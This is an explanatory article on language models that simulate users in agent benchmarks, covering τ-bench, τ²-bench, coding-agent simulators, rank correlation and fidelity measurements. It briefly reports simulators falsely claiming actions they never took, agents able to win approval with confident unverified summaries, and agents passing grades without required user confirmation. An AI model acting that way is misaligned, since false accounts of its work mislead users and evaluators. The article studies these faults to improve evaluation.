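# Simulated Users as Feedback Providers in the Evaluation of AI Agents

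## What a simulated user does in an agent evaluation

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a language model that plays the person an AI agent works for. The agent is also a language model, and it carries out a task over many steps using tools, files or databases. It needs a user to state the task, answer questions and object when the work is wrong. In a test, a paid participant can fill this role, but now it is often filled by a second model with a paragraph of instructions. In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) set the goal as a program that can reproduce every action a specific user may take while attempting a specific task with a specific system. They suspect that a perfect simulator would be as hard to build as artificial general intelligence, but they argue that evaluators can get useful results from a simulator that is far from perfect.

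### One session and its parts

In one task from *τ-bench*, a set of customer-service tests (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the simulator is told to play Mei Davis, an online shop customer who is in debt, sad and very brief. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

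The agent sees none of this. It has tools for looking up and changing orders, and the shop's written policy, which allows one return or one exchange per delivered order. So the agent has to find out who is writing, look up the order, explain that she must choose, and work out that the return saves her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. Once she confirms, it should book the return and nothing else. The simulator then sends a stop signal and the session ends.

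The *task* is Mei's instruction and the correct result. The *environment* is the order database, the tools and the policy. The *rollout* is the record of every message, tool call and tool result in the attempt, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a transcript or trajectory. A short program assigns the *grade* by checking that the final database matches the expected one and that both dollar amounts appear in the agent's messages. The grade is either pass or fail, which researchers call a binary reward. Mei's opinion of the service is not part of it. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent could pass even if it booked the return without her explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

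Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write the conversation down as a loop. In simplified notation, the simulator draws its message at turn $t$ from a probability distribution,

$$m_t \sim P(\text{message} \mid K_{\text{user}}, W, h_t),$$

where $K_{\text{user}}$ is what the simulator knows about the user's aims and background, $W$ is the user's style of writing, and $h_t$ is the conversation before that turn. The agent then replies on the basis of its own information $K_{\text{agent}}$, the conversation and the new message. Everything interesting depends on $K_{\text{user}}$ and $K_{\text{agent}}$ being different. An agent that could read Mei's instruction would have no reason to talk to her, and the test would measure only its skill with the order tools.

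Commercial toolkits run much the same loop. AWS's *User simulation* describes a program that sends the agent an opening message and passes the agent's reply to the simulator. The simulator returns private reasoning, the next message, and a yes-or-no signal for whether it has reached its goal. The loop repeats until the signal is yes or the session reaches a limit, ten turns by default. Separate graders then score the whole session.

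### Writing the user's lines and judging the work

A simulator can generate the user's turns, evaluate the agent's performance, or do both. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Xuhui Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate jobs. The simulated Mei Davis does only the first. In the 2026 study, language models played the customer and also filled in the survey given to the human participants, which asked whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient it was and whether they would use it again. A model might play a customer convincingly but evaluate the agent poorly, or the reverse, so evidence about how well it does one job does not show how well it does the other.

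The roles overlap at one point, because even a simulator that never fills in a survey determines when the session ends. If it signals satisfaction with a half-finished task, the session stops and any later grader has to assess the incomplete work.

Evaluators who want more than a database check, but don't want the simulated user to grade the agent, can use an *LLM judge*. This is a language model that reads a rollout it took no part in and labels or scores it against written criteria. Anthropic gives the example of a customer who wants a refund. Code can confirm that the refund went through and count the turns, while a judge can assess whether the agent explained the outcome clearly or showed empathy. A judge may give different answers on different runs, and someone has to check its answers against those of human graders.

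Xuhui Zhou and colleagues checked a judge built on GPT-5 that screened out sessions in which a paid participant had role-played badly or rushed the survey. One of the researchers labelled 51 sessions by hand, and the judge's labels matched on 43 of them. Random labelling at the same pass rates would match on about 62% of sessions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.6. Most of the mismatches were sessions the judge failed too strictly. The researcher would have kept six of the 15 sessions it failed, but rejected only two of the 36 it passed. That much strictness is tolerable when the aim is a clean dataset, but it would be a real problem in a judge that grades agents.

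### Two kinds of round

"Round" has two meanings in this field. One is a *feedback round*, in which the user reacts to the agent's work during a session and the agent continues. Mei Davis needs a handful of these, but building something takes more. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Hengguang Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Xuhui Zhou's) draws on real sessions in which people and agents made things like web apps, games and design assets. In its set of longer projects, the median session had 26 user turns, and about one in ten had 65 or more.

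In an *improvement round*, developers collect rollouts, grade them, change the agent and test it again. The change may be a reworded prompt, a new tool or further training of the model. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains the model on 80 retail tasks and holds out 34 others, 10 for development and 24 for the test. The language model gpt-oss-120b simulates the customer, and the reward is a pass-or-fail check of the database.

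An odd reply from the simulator in a feedback round spoils one session, but a habit it shows in every session can change how the agent behaves, because each improvement round reinforces whatever worked on that simulator.

### Why not use people?

Here is an illustrative calculation, with invented but ordinary numbers. A team has 200 tasks and wants to compare 5 agents over 4 improvement rounds:

- 200 tasks × 5 agents × 4 rounds = 4,000 sessions
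- 4,000 sessions × 20 minutes = 80,000 minutes, or about 1,330 hours

Twenty minutes per session is realistic. The conversations that Dou and colleagues collected, on maths tutoring and document writing, took slightly longer on average. They paid participants $20 an hour, and at that rate the wages for 4,000 sessions would be roughly $27,000. Their total cost was about $10,000 for 909 conversations, or $11 each, which would bring the imaginary project to $44,000. That covers only one attempt per task. Agents' results vary from run to run, so evaluators normally want several attempts, and four per task would mean 16,000 sessions.

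*Faithful Simulation of User–Agent–Environment Interactions for Scalable LLM Agent Evaluation* calls testing with people "prohibitively costly". That is surely true for a university group, but a company that trains its own models can easily afford $44,000. The delay is probably a bigger problem for the company, because a developer who changes a prompt would like a result within hours. Simulation is still far cheaper, at under 3% of the cost of human evaluation by Dou and colleagues' estimate.

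Spending more money also doesn't make results comparable between rounds. The participants in the second improvement round are rarely the same as those in the first, and people differ a lot. Dou and colleagues looked at 186 pairs of participants who had worked on the same kind of document topic with the same assistant. In 78.5% of the pairs, the two participants rated the interaction differently, and in 41.9% their ratings were more than one point apart on a ten-point scale. In about a third of 34 maths tutoring pairs, only one participant reached the right answer. So if an agent scores 7.1 in March and 7.4 in May, part of the gain may come from the change in participants. A bigger panel averages out individual differences, but it can't correct for a different sort of person signing up in May. Inviting the same people back doesn't solve the problem either, because their responses can change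 through fatigue and learning effects, which Balog and Zhai list among the reasons why user studies are hard to reproduce.

A simulated user has no memory of the previous round unless someone gives it one, but it stays the same user only if its underlying model stays the same. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, the default model in the *User simulation* settings is "gemini-flash-latest". A name like that refers to a newer model when a new version comes out, so a team that wants a constant user across improvement rounds has to specify a fixed version.

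Writing the customer's lines in advance is cheaper than using people or simulators, but it works badly for evaluating agents. An agent that needs two pieces of information may ask for both at once or one after the other, and a fixed script suits only one of these. Melnyk and Sangameswaran (2025), in *Announcing User Simulation in ADK Evaluation*, complain that such scripts break "with the slightest change in your agent's behavior". They instead give the simulator a fixed opening line and a plan, for example to have the agent roll a 20-sided die and then check whether the result is prime, and the simulator generates the rest of the user's lines.

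### From dialogue acts to prompts

Researchers who built spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking flights, ran into the shortage of users in the 1990s. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical stand-in, the bigram model, which consists of one set of probabilities:

$$P(a_u \mid a_s),$$

the chance that the user takes action $a_u$ when the system has just taken action $a_s$. The actions were abstract moves such as "provide destination city", with no wording attached. Since the model looked back only one step, its replies fitted the last question and often made no sense in the dialogue as a whole. Later versions added an explicit goal to keep the user consistent. In 2005 Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tested three models of this family on a collection of 697 recorded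 travel-booking dialogues. Simple statistics were still enough to tell the simulated dialogues from the real ones.

The *agenda-based* simulator followed in 2007. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, gave the simulated user a goal and a stack of things still to say. The stack is a crude form of memory that keeps the user working toward the goal. In the paper's example, the user wants the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer. The system offers a wine bar and asks about price. The simulator puts "cheap" on the stack and a correction on top of it, so the user first says "No, beer please!" and gives the price in a later turn.

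One dialogue system trained on 60,000 simulated conversations, more than any human panel would have supplied. Then 40 people held 160 real conversations with it, and 145 of those ended with a correct recommendation. Many later evaluations dropped this arrangement of training with simulated users and testing with people.

Language models changed what a simulator could say and how much work it took to build one. The prompt-based simulators that Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* date from 2023 onwards. They need only a description of the user and the conversation so far, with no hand-made list of actions and no training on dialogues from the task. But their behaviour is harder to control. The designer of an older, rule-based simulator could make a user more patient by changing a number, and knew what effect the change would have. A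 developer can now write "patience: low" in a profile, but Balog and Zhai warn that human limits of this kind are hard to enforce strictly in a language model.

Simulated users have since become a standard part of agent benchmarks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives them their own category, which includes UserBench, where the user reveals preferences gradually, and τ²-bench, where the user also has tools and can change the environment. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with an agent that searches, books and cancels. Some benchmarks now grade the simulated user too. *ToolTurns* (2026), for example, uses a separate LLM judge to score the simulator on seven qualities, including realism and clarity. In thousands of simulated scenarios, *Faithful Simulation of User–Agent–Environment Interactions for Scalable LLM Agent Evaluation* found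 that the type of user strongly affected how well agents did.

### Comparing two rankings

Most evaluations exist to choose between agents, so a natural check on a simulator is whether it puts agents in the same order as real users do. Rank correlation measures this. Suppose that five agents get the following success rates (the numbers are invented):

| Agent | With people | Rank | With a simulator | Rank |
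|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 82% | 1 |
| B | 64% | 2 | 74% | 3 |
| C | 58% | 3 | 77% | 2 |
| D | 51% | 4 | 69% | 4 |
| E | 40% | 5 | 60% | 5 |

Kendall's rank correlation goes through every pair of agents. Five agents make ten pairs. People and simulator agree on the order in nine and disagree in one, B against C, so the result is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's rank correlation works from the gaps between the ranks. B and C are each one place off, the squared gaps add up to 2, and the formula gives

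$$1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.9.$$

Both measures range from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed orders, with values near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

With only five agents, some of this agreement could be luck. Five of the 120 possible orderings agree with the human order at least as well as this one, so a simulator that ranked agents at random would do this well about 4% of the time. Dou and colleagues get more points to compare by splitting nine models' results into 27 groups by difficulty or document type.

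A high rank correlation can also hide errors that matter to an evaluator. The simulator in the table overstates every agent's success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points, and neither coefficient reflects this. A company that requires 75% success before launch would release agents A and C based on the simulator's figures, although neither reaches 75% with people. Kendall's measure also doesn't account for where in the table a swap occurs. If the simulator had swapped A and B instead, the result would still be 0.8, but the company would have picked the wrong agent.

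## How a simulated user conducts a session

A simulated user influences an agent's score mainly through what it tells the agent and when, and through when it decides the work is finished. In most systems, a single prompt that the agent never sees controls all of this.

### What goes into one turn

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, prints the instructions for a simulated shop customer named Ivan Hernandez. He wants to know when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. Otherwise he keeps everything. The prompt lists what he knows (his name, user ID and postcode) and, separately, what he doesn't (the shipping status, the shop's cancellation rules and his own email address). He must also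 be polite, brief and firm.

The list of unknowns is needed because a language model will make up an email address if asked for one. The agent would then search for a customer who doesn't exist and be penalized for the failed lookup. So the general rules in the prompt forbid making up details, and the simulated user must treat anything missing from the instructions as unknown.

A simulated user's persona also affects how well agents do. Barres and colleagues made some of their simulated phone customers a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and fairly good with phones. Others were a 64-year-old retired librarian who worries that a restart will delete photos of the grandchildren. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the customer had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so omitting the persona doesn't produce an average user.

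Some simulators get more material. *SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds extracts from the company's product catalogue and help pages, because a real customer has probably read some of them before writing. With these extracts, the simulator exposed an average of 38.6 distinct faults in a sales agent, compared with 13.6 without them. A language model compiled the lists of faults, and its judgments agreed only moderately well with those of human experts, but the difference between the two averages is large. In *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), the simulator also sees the web page on which the agent runs. At each step it either acts on the page, for example by clicking or typing, or calls a tool that looks something up.

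Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, write the ordinary, prompt-only simulator as

$$u_t \sim \pi(u_t \mid G, H_{t-1}, a_t).$$

This formula is much the same as Dou and colleagues', with different symbols. The distribution $\pi$ is the user's *policy*, $G$ is all the user's private information (the goal, the facts and the persona), $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, and $a_t$ is the agent's latest message.

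A good question from the agent moves a fact from $G$ into $H$. When the agent asks who is writing, Ivan's name and postcode move across. His condition about the gift card should move only after the agent has told him that it can't cancel a single item. By the end, $H$ has to contain enough of $G$ for the agent to take the right action, and the test measures how well the agent draws those facts out. A simulator that puts all of $G$ into its opening message, which is called front-loading, does that part of the job for the agent. The agent knows the shop's policy and Ivan doesn't, so he can ask for things that the policy doesn't allow and the agent has to refuse.

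τ²-bench relies on a few sentences in the simulator's prompt to control what it reveals at each turn. The simulator is supposed to wait until the agent asks for a specific piece of information before providing it, paraphrase its instructions, and perform one action at a time if the agent requests several. No separate mechanism enforces these rules, and the model writes each message based on them and the conversation so far.

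The same prompt defines three ways to end a session. The simulator sends one signal when it has reached its goal, a second when the agent transfers it to someone else, and a third when its instructions don't cover the situation. Ivan can't see the order database, so he has to believe the agent if it says it has cancelled the order. Shea et al. and Lu et al. also set a maximum number of turns.

### From the instruction to the database check

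Another customer in τ-bench, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from an order he has received for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. The agent has to identify him, find the order, check that it has been delivered, look up the available versions and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. Under the shop's policy, the exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent has to collect both items before calling it. In a run that Yao and colleagues describe, the agent exchanges one item too early and can no longer exchange the other.

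The pass-or-fail reward is the product of the two checks that Mei Davis's session also went through,

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

one on the final database and one on what the agent told the customer, each worth 0 or 1. Yusuf's half-finished exchange leaves the database in the wrong state, so $r_{\text{action}} = 0$ and the agent fails, however helpful it was.

The check ignores how the session reached the final database, so the simulator can phrase its requests in any way. But the instruction must lead to exactly one correct database, which is why these customers have such detailed fallback plans. A simulator that improvises can therefore ruin a session. If it made Yusuf decide to keep his old thermostat, an agent that did what he asked would fail the task.

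### When the user can act too

In τ-bench the simulated customer can only talk. τ²-bench adds a telecom setting where a customer with a broken phone also has to act on the phone. The simulated user gets 30 tools, half for reading the state of a simulated phone and half for changing it. The agent has 13 separate tools for the company's customer records.

Barres and colleagues model this as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*. "Decentralised" means that two players act, and "partially observable" means that each sees only part of the situation. In simplified notation, the full state is

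$$S = S_{\text{agent}} \times S_{\text{user}} \times S_{\text{history}},$$

where the first part is the company's database, the second is the phone and the third is everything that has happened so far. At each step one player either sends a message or uses a tool. The agent can't read $S_{\text{user}}$ directly. It has to ask the user to look.

In one task, the setup program switches on airplane mode and loosens the SIM card in the phone of a customer named John Smith. The simulator's instructions don't mention either fault. They say that his phone has shown "No Service" for hours, that he'll express mild frustration if the first fix fails, and that he'll consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal.

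John reports the problem and gives his name and number when the agent asks for identification. The agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. The simulator calls a tool that returns the phone's full network status, which lists the SIM card as invalid. John says that airplane mode is on and there are no bars, but he doesn't mention the SIM card because the agent didn't ask about it. He turns airplane mode off at the agent's request, but there's still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card and has him take it out and put it back, and the bars appear. John thanks the agent and ends the session. A program confirms that the phone's service status is "connected", and the agent passes.

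This user has a much easier job than Ivan. He doesn't have to imagine what his phone shows, and he can observe whether his condition for stopping has been met. To check whether this helps, two annotators reviewed each conversation in a set where GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. They found user errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Critical errors, which made the task impossible to complete, appeared in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. Barres and colleagues credit the tools for the improvement, which is plausible, but the telecom tasks also differ in other ways. For instance, a program assembled them from small, tested parts. The comparison of critical errors also rests on few cases, since the sample of 50 telecom conversations contained only three.

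Sharing control with a user made the tasks harder for the agents. When GPT-4.1 received a written summary of the problem and could operate the phone itself, its success rate was 18 percentage points higher than when it had to guide a user through the same steps. For o4-mini the gap was 25 points. Both models date from the spring of 2025, and later ones do far better. GPT-5.5 solves about 90% of telecom tasks with most of the simulators compared in UserProxyBench, which is discussed below.

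### A simulated developer

Coding benchmarks traditionally give the agent a complete specification and no further input. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 such tasks and gives the specification to a simulated developer instead. The developer's manner is modelled on thousands of messages in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between people and coding agents. The most common type of user in SWE-chat is the "expert nitpicker", who writes short, casual messages and cares about exact details. In the most common kind of session, the agent writes nearly all of the code.

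Following its prompt, the simulator opens with a brief, vague request and approves any reasonable plan. Once there is code, it raises one problem at a time. Before approving the result, it must check the specification for anything visible from outside the program, such as a function name or a setting, that neither the code nor its own feedback has covered.

In one task, the simulated developer asks for a layer that carries several data streams over a single connection. It accepts the agent's plan but asks for the constructor to also return an error. Over the next rounds it corrects the configuration fields, then a set of counters, then the method that opens a stream, and then asks for a missing method that returns the stream's ID. A simulator without the persona and the disclosure rules gives the full specification in its first message, makes one small comment on the plan and approves the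 first version of the code.

The simulator and the agent run in separate containers. The simulator can search and read the agent's files with commands such as git and grep, but it can't change the code or run the tests. It doesn't have the final tests, and its approval doesn't affect the grade, which comes from the original benchmark's checks.

| Agent | Full specification at the start | Plain simulator | Expert nitpicker |
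|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

The nitpicker in this comparison runs on Opus 4.7. For the two strongest agents, most of the drop comes with the move to a conversation, and the persona adds little. For GPT-5.5, the results with the two simulators differ by three tasks out of 75. The persona mostly makes sessions longer, from three or four exchanges to about seven for most agents.

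The choice of model behind the simulator matters at least as much. When GPT-5.5 simulated the developer, sessions with the GPT-5.5 agent averaged 13 exchanges, compared with 7 when Opus 4.7 did, and the simulator inspected the agent's files about five times as often. The top two agents also changed order. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7% with one simulator and trailed it by 24.0% to 30.7% with the other. Those gaps are two and five tasks, so chance could explain the reversal, but neither result alone is a sound basis for choosing an agent.

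The simulator's mistakes can count against the agent here too. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model label the causes of 287 failed attempts, and about 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulator had never mentioned. In one case, the simulator asked only for a version of a function that took two arguments. The agent wrote that version and failed because the final tests called the function with one argument and relied on a built-in list of allowed websites.

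A more basic objection is that real developers often discover what they want when they see the code, whereas this simulator has the full specification from the start and withholds it. Asking good questions early gains an agent little, because the simulator is instructed to avoid long clarification interviews and leave many decisions to the agent. Real developers may behave this way too, but the benchmark therefore rewards working patiently through corrections more than asking good questions.

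The agent also affects when the session ends, since it submits the final work. In most of its sessions, Kimi K2.6 submitted after the first correction, before the simulator could raise anything else.

### Seeing the work

A simulator that reads only the agent's messages can't verify them. If a coding agent writes that it has fixed the bug and all tests pass, the simulator has no grounds for disagreeing, so the agent can win approval with a confident summary. Raghavendra and colleagues' prompt forbids the simulator from approving work based on a summary when it can't inspect the code.

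*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) gives the simulator even more information: the full task, the reference solution and, at every turn, a list of the agent's code changes. The simulator plays one of three roles: an expert nitpicker, a vague requester who leaves most decisions to the agent, or a mind changer who reverses course midway. A second model, the validator, checks each message before the agent sees it. If the message strays from the task or doesn't fit the role, the validator sends it back with a reason and the simulator tries again. The session ends when the simulator returns "done" or reaches the turn limit.

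Even with all that information, the simulator can still misjudge when to stop. In one session, the vague requester asked whether a correct one-line fix would handle every case. The agent responded with a large rewrite that broke 10 of the 13 previously passing tests. The simulator could see the rewrite but said it looked fine and ended the session.

This was typical of the pilot study, which covered 11 tasks with each of the three roles. Of the 33 sessions, 22 ended in failure. Only one of those reached the limit of ten turns, and the simulator ended the other 21. In five of those 21, the agent had fixed the original bug but broken something else, which is hard to notice without running the tests. In the remaining 16, it hadn't fully fixed the original bug, although the simulator had the correct solution to compare with. The high failure rate is unsurprising because the agent ran on Gemini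 2.5 Flash, an old and fairly weak model, but the early approvals were the simulator's errors.

Giving the simulated user the reference solution creates a different risk, because the user can reveal parts of it. In one session the nitpicker dictated how to write a line of code. There is little sign that this inflated the results, as agents solved three or four of the 11 tasks with the user in each role and three when they received the full task at once.

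In *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user can also change the files. The simulator has a persona, a hidden goal, a limit on what this user could reasonably know, and a plan of the session's possible stages, with no fixed wording. After each stretch of work, it reviews the agent's reply and the files it has permission to see. It might then edit the agent's draft or replace a table that an analysis depends on. If it replaces the table, the agent has to notice that its earlier results are out of date, read the new table and redo everything that depends on it. A text-only user could announce a new table, but announcing every change would make the test much easier for an agent that had already read the old one.

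This freedom makes grading harder because the correct result depends on what the user did. When Zou and colleagues build a task, they record which outputs depend on which inputs, so the grader can derive the expected values from the source data and what happened in the session. They generated about 64,900 such environments, mainly to train agents.

### An agenda outside the prompt

The environment enforces some of the controls described so far, while others depend on the simulator following its prompt. John Smith's phone, for example, will show a signal only if someone has fixed it, whatever the simulator says. Nothing in the environment enforces the instruction to disclose information gradually. *CoworkerBench* (2026) draws this distinction when it compares benchmarks with simulated people, recording whether each control is built into the environment, only requested in the prompt, or absent.

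Zheng and colleagues move one more control out of the prompt, the record of what the user still has to do. They do it with a stack of pending items, an idea from the agenda-based simulators of 2007. Each turn has two steps:

$$S_t = \Phi(S_{t-1}, G, H_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad u_t \sim \pi(u_t \mid S_t, G, H_{t-1}, a_t).$$

In the first step, a language model updates the stack $S_t$ using four permitted operations. *Push* adds a new item on top, *pop* removes the top item, *modify* rewrites an item, and *wait* leaves the stack unchanged. In the second step, the model writes the message, focusing on the top item with access to the rest of the stack.

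For Ivan Hernandez, the stack might start with the question about delivery on top and the air purifier below it. When the agent asks who he is, the simulator pushes "identify yourself", gives his name and postcode, and pops the item. When the agent says that the order hasn't shipped, the simulator pops the delivery question, which leaves the air purifier on top. If the agent then explains that it can't cancel a single item, the simulator changes that entry to "cancel the whole order if the refund can go to a gift card". An ordinary simulator has to work this out again from the full conversation at every turn.

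On retail tasks, an LLM judge found that ARGUS violated one of the user's constraints in 21.7% of conversations, compared with 39.3% to 46.6% for five other simulators. It left goals incomplete in 10.6%, against 18.3% to 21.0%, and stopped too soon in 6.4%, against 8.2% to 11.8%. The stack made little difference to mistakes in if-then instructions, because the same language model as before still has to detect when the condition is met. These mistakes occurred in 11.7% of conversations, against 12.6% to 14.7%.

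A better-behaved simulated user can raise or lower the agent's score. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the standard τ²-bench simulator with ARGUS, using the largest simulator model they tried, the agent's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% on retail tasks but fell from 47.2% to 42.4% on airline tasks. The judge rated the simulator's behaviour as much better on both. A user who forgets half of the request makes the agent fail, while one who gives too much away or settles for less helps it pass, so fixing both faults has no predictable effect on the score.

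ARGUS has no check on the stack itself, so a wrong update carries over into later messages. It also needs a goal that someone can break into items, so it suits an order cancellation better than an open-ended design project.

### How often simulators break their instructions

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how well simulators follow their instructions, separately from how well the agent performs. They used 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks from the τ-bench family. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the user's private instructions and the general rules into pass-or-fail criteria, 2,141 in all. Each criterion had to quote the passage it was based on, and a second model reviewed the criteria. Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them.

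A session counts as faithful only if the simulator passes every criterion that applies:

$$f_i = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{c_{ij} \text{ passes}\}.$$

The bold 1 equals one if the simulator passes criterion $j$ in session $i$ and zero otherwise, so a single failure makes the whole product zero. With about 5.7 criteria per task, a simulator that independently passed each one 97% of the time would be faithful in only about 84% of sessions.

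GPT-5.5 was the agent in every session, and only the simulator changed:

| Simulator | Cost per session | Agent's success rate | Faithful sessions | Faithful sessions, telecom only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.056 | 79.6% | 86.4% | 71.1% |
| Gemma-31B | $0.018 | 73.7% | 84.5% | 78.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $0.184 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-26B | $0.015 | 72.0% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
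| GPT-4.1-mini | $0.006 | 72.0% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | $0.025 | 77.9% | 61.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.014 | 64.4% | 59.9% | 32.5% |

The same agent succeeded on 64.4% to 79.6% of tasks, depending on which model simulated the user. More expensive simulators weren't reliably better at following their instructions. Gemma-31B, which anyone can download, followed them more faithfully than Sonnet 4.6 at about a tenth of the price, although Sonnet ran without its extended reasoning.

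The most common fault by far was early disclosure, with 480 failures. Qwen3.6-35B opened one telecom session by giving John Smith's name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. Simulators also made false claims about the phone's state, even though they had tools that gave them true information about it. In one session, Gemma-26B's simulated customer said he was switching off airplane mode, but the model never called the tool and the phone stayed in airplane mode. In another, the same model said a picture message had gone through, although the last check had shown a failure.

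Departures from the goal, such as stopping too soon or accepting a result that the instructions rule out, were rarer, with 134 failures. However, they were more strongly associated with lower agent reward. The agent's success rate was on average 51.5 percentage points lower in sessions with such a failure than in comparable sessions without one. For early disclosure, the difference was only 4.3 points, and its direction varied by simulator and domain.

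An evaluator can't use the agent's reward to tell whether the simulated user is behaving faithfully. The simulated user committed at least one violation in 24.4% of the sessions in which the agent succeeded. On telecom tasks, the agent's success rate was 94.7% whether Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user, but the share of faithful sessions was 47.4% with Sonnet 4.6 and 73.7% with GPT-4.1-mini.

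Early disclosure reduces the agent's work. In successful sessions with a user who revealed too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. GPT-5.5 would probably have asked for the disclosed facts anyway, which would explain why early disclosure hardly affected its success. An agent that often fails to ask would get more help from such a user. Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent, so the small effect on success may not hold for weaker ones.

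Zheng and colleagues are more pessimistic about the same problem. They call a success "illusory" if the simulator broke any of its rules during the session. By this measure, 48.1% to 60.6% of successes with ordinary simulators were illusory, compared with 33.6% with ARGUS. But a violation doesn't mean that the agent would have failed without it. Jain and Sandhu's comparison suggests that, with a strong agent, many of these successes would have happened anyway.

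The telecom figures are harder to reconcile with those of Barres and colleagues, who found that simulated users made the fewest errors in that domain. Averaged over the seven simulators in the table, only about 55% of telecom sessions were faithful, compared with roughly 80% in each of the other three domains. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference, since GPT-4.1-mini, the closest relative of the model that Barres and colleagues used, did about equally well in telecom, airline and retail. Strict scoring may explain some of the rest, because every detail the user volunteers counts as a violation and a telecom task consists largely of finding things out from the user. A real customer might well give their name and number in the first message, but Jain and Sandhu say explicitly that they measure obedience to the benchmark's instructions rather than resemblance to real people.

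Jain and Sandhu's grader also misses some faults. For telecom tasks, they could check without a language model whether the simulated user had carried out the required actions on the phone. In 54 of 658 sessions it hadn't, and in 23 of those 54 the grader had passed the simulated user on every criterion.

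## Replaying recorded sessions with a different agent

Ivan Hernandez and John Smith are invented users, so a simulator can only be faithful to the instructions someone wrote for them. Recorded sessions between developers and coding agents involve real users doing real work. In a *replay*, an evaluator gives the same job to a newer agent, with a simulator standing in for the original user, to see whether the new agent serves that user better.

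The user's messages in a recorded session are hard to reuse with a different agent because they were replies to what happened in that session. In one session, a developer wanted a small patch to a command-line tool so that `entire explain` would print its help text when it received an argument without a flag. When the agent started editing, the developer rejected the edit and told it to create a branch first. Later the developer ran a code review that suggested a short hint explaining why the help text appears, and asked the agent to add it if the change was small.

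Another agent might create the branch without prompting, and the recorded complaint would then no longer apply. If its review didn't suggest a hint, the last request would make no sense either. The recording doesn't show what the developer would have said instead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page describes data with 31,930 prompts from coding sessions, and only one system answered each prompt.

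Giving a simulator the developer's goal and letting it improvise avoids the mistimed complaints, but the conversation can drift from the original task. The simulator can also misrepresent the developer. Hengguang Zhou and colleagues warn that a profile extracted from a bad session may treat anger at the old agent as a permanent trait, so the simulated user stays angry with a new agent that has done nothing wrong.

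*VibeSWEBench* (Islam, Ali and colleagues) avoids using a simulator by converting recorded failures into separate single-turn tasks that keep the human's corrections. These tasks can test whether an agent uses a correction well, but not how many corrections it would have needed. To measure that, someone has to decide what the user would have said to the new agent.

### From 11,260 sessions to 109 tasks

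*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 11,260 sessions from four public collections and kept 109, just under 1%. SWE-chat supplied about half of the raw sessions and 48 of the final tasks.

Fixed rules first selected sessions with several genuine user messages, code edits and an identifiable public repository, and excluded those in which the human had written most of the final change. A language model then rejected sessions whose main result depended on something outside the repository, such as a deployment, private credentials or the handling of pull requests. For each remaining session, an agent in a sandbox restored the repository to its starting state, found out how to build and test it, wrote checks and drafted the simulator's instructions.

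The remaining sessions have a clear aim and a result that someone can check. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the set therefore includes little ambiguous, open-ended work. That is a loss, because replies are probably hardest to predict when users are still working out what they want.

### When the simulated user speaks

The new agent starts with the restored repository and the user's original opening request. Each time it finishes a turn, the simulator consults three things:

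- *Anchors*, which stay fixed for the whole replay. They describe who the user is, what they wanted and what led them to step in during the recorded session.
- A summary of the turn that has just ended, including what the agent did, what it wrote and which files changed.
- Its memory of the replay so far, including the times it chose to say nothing.

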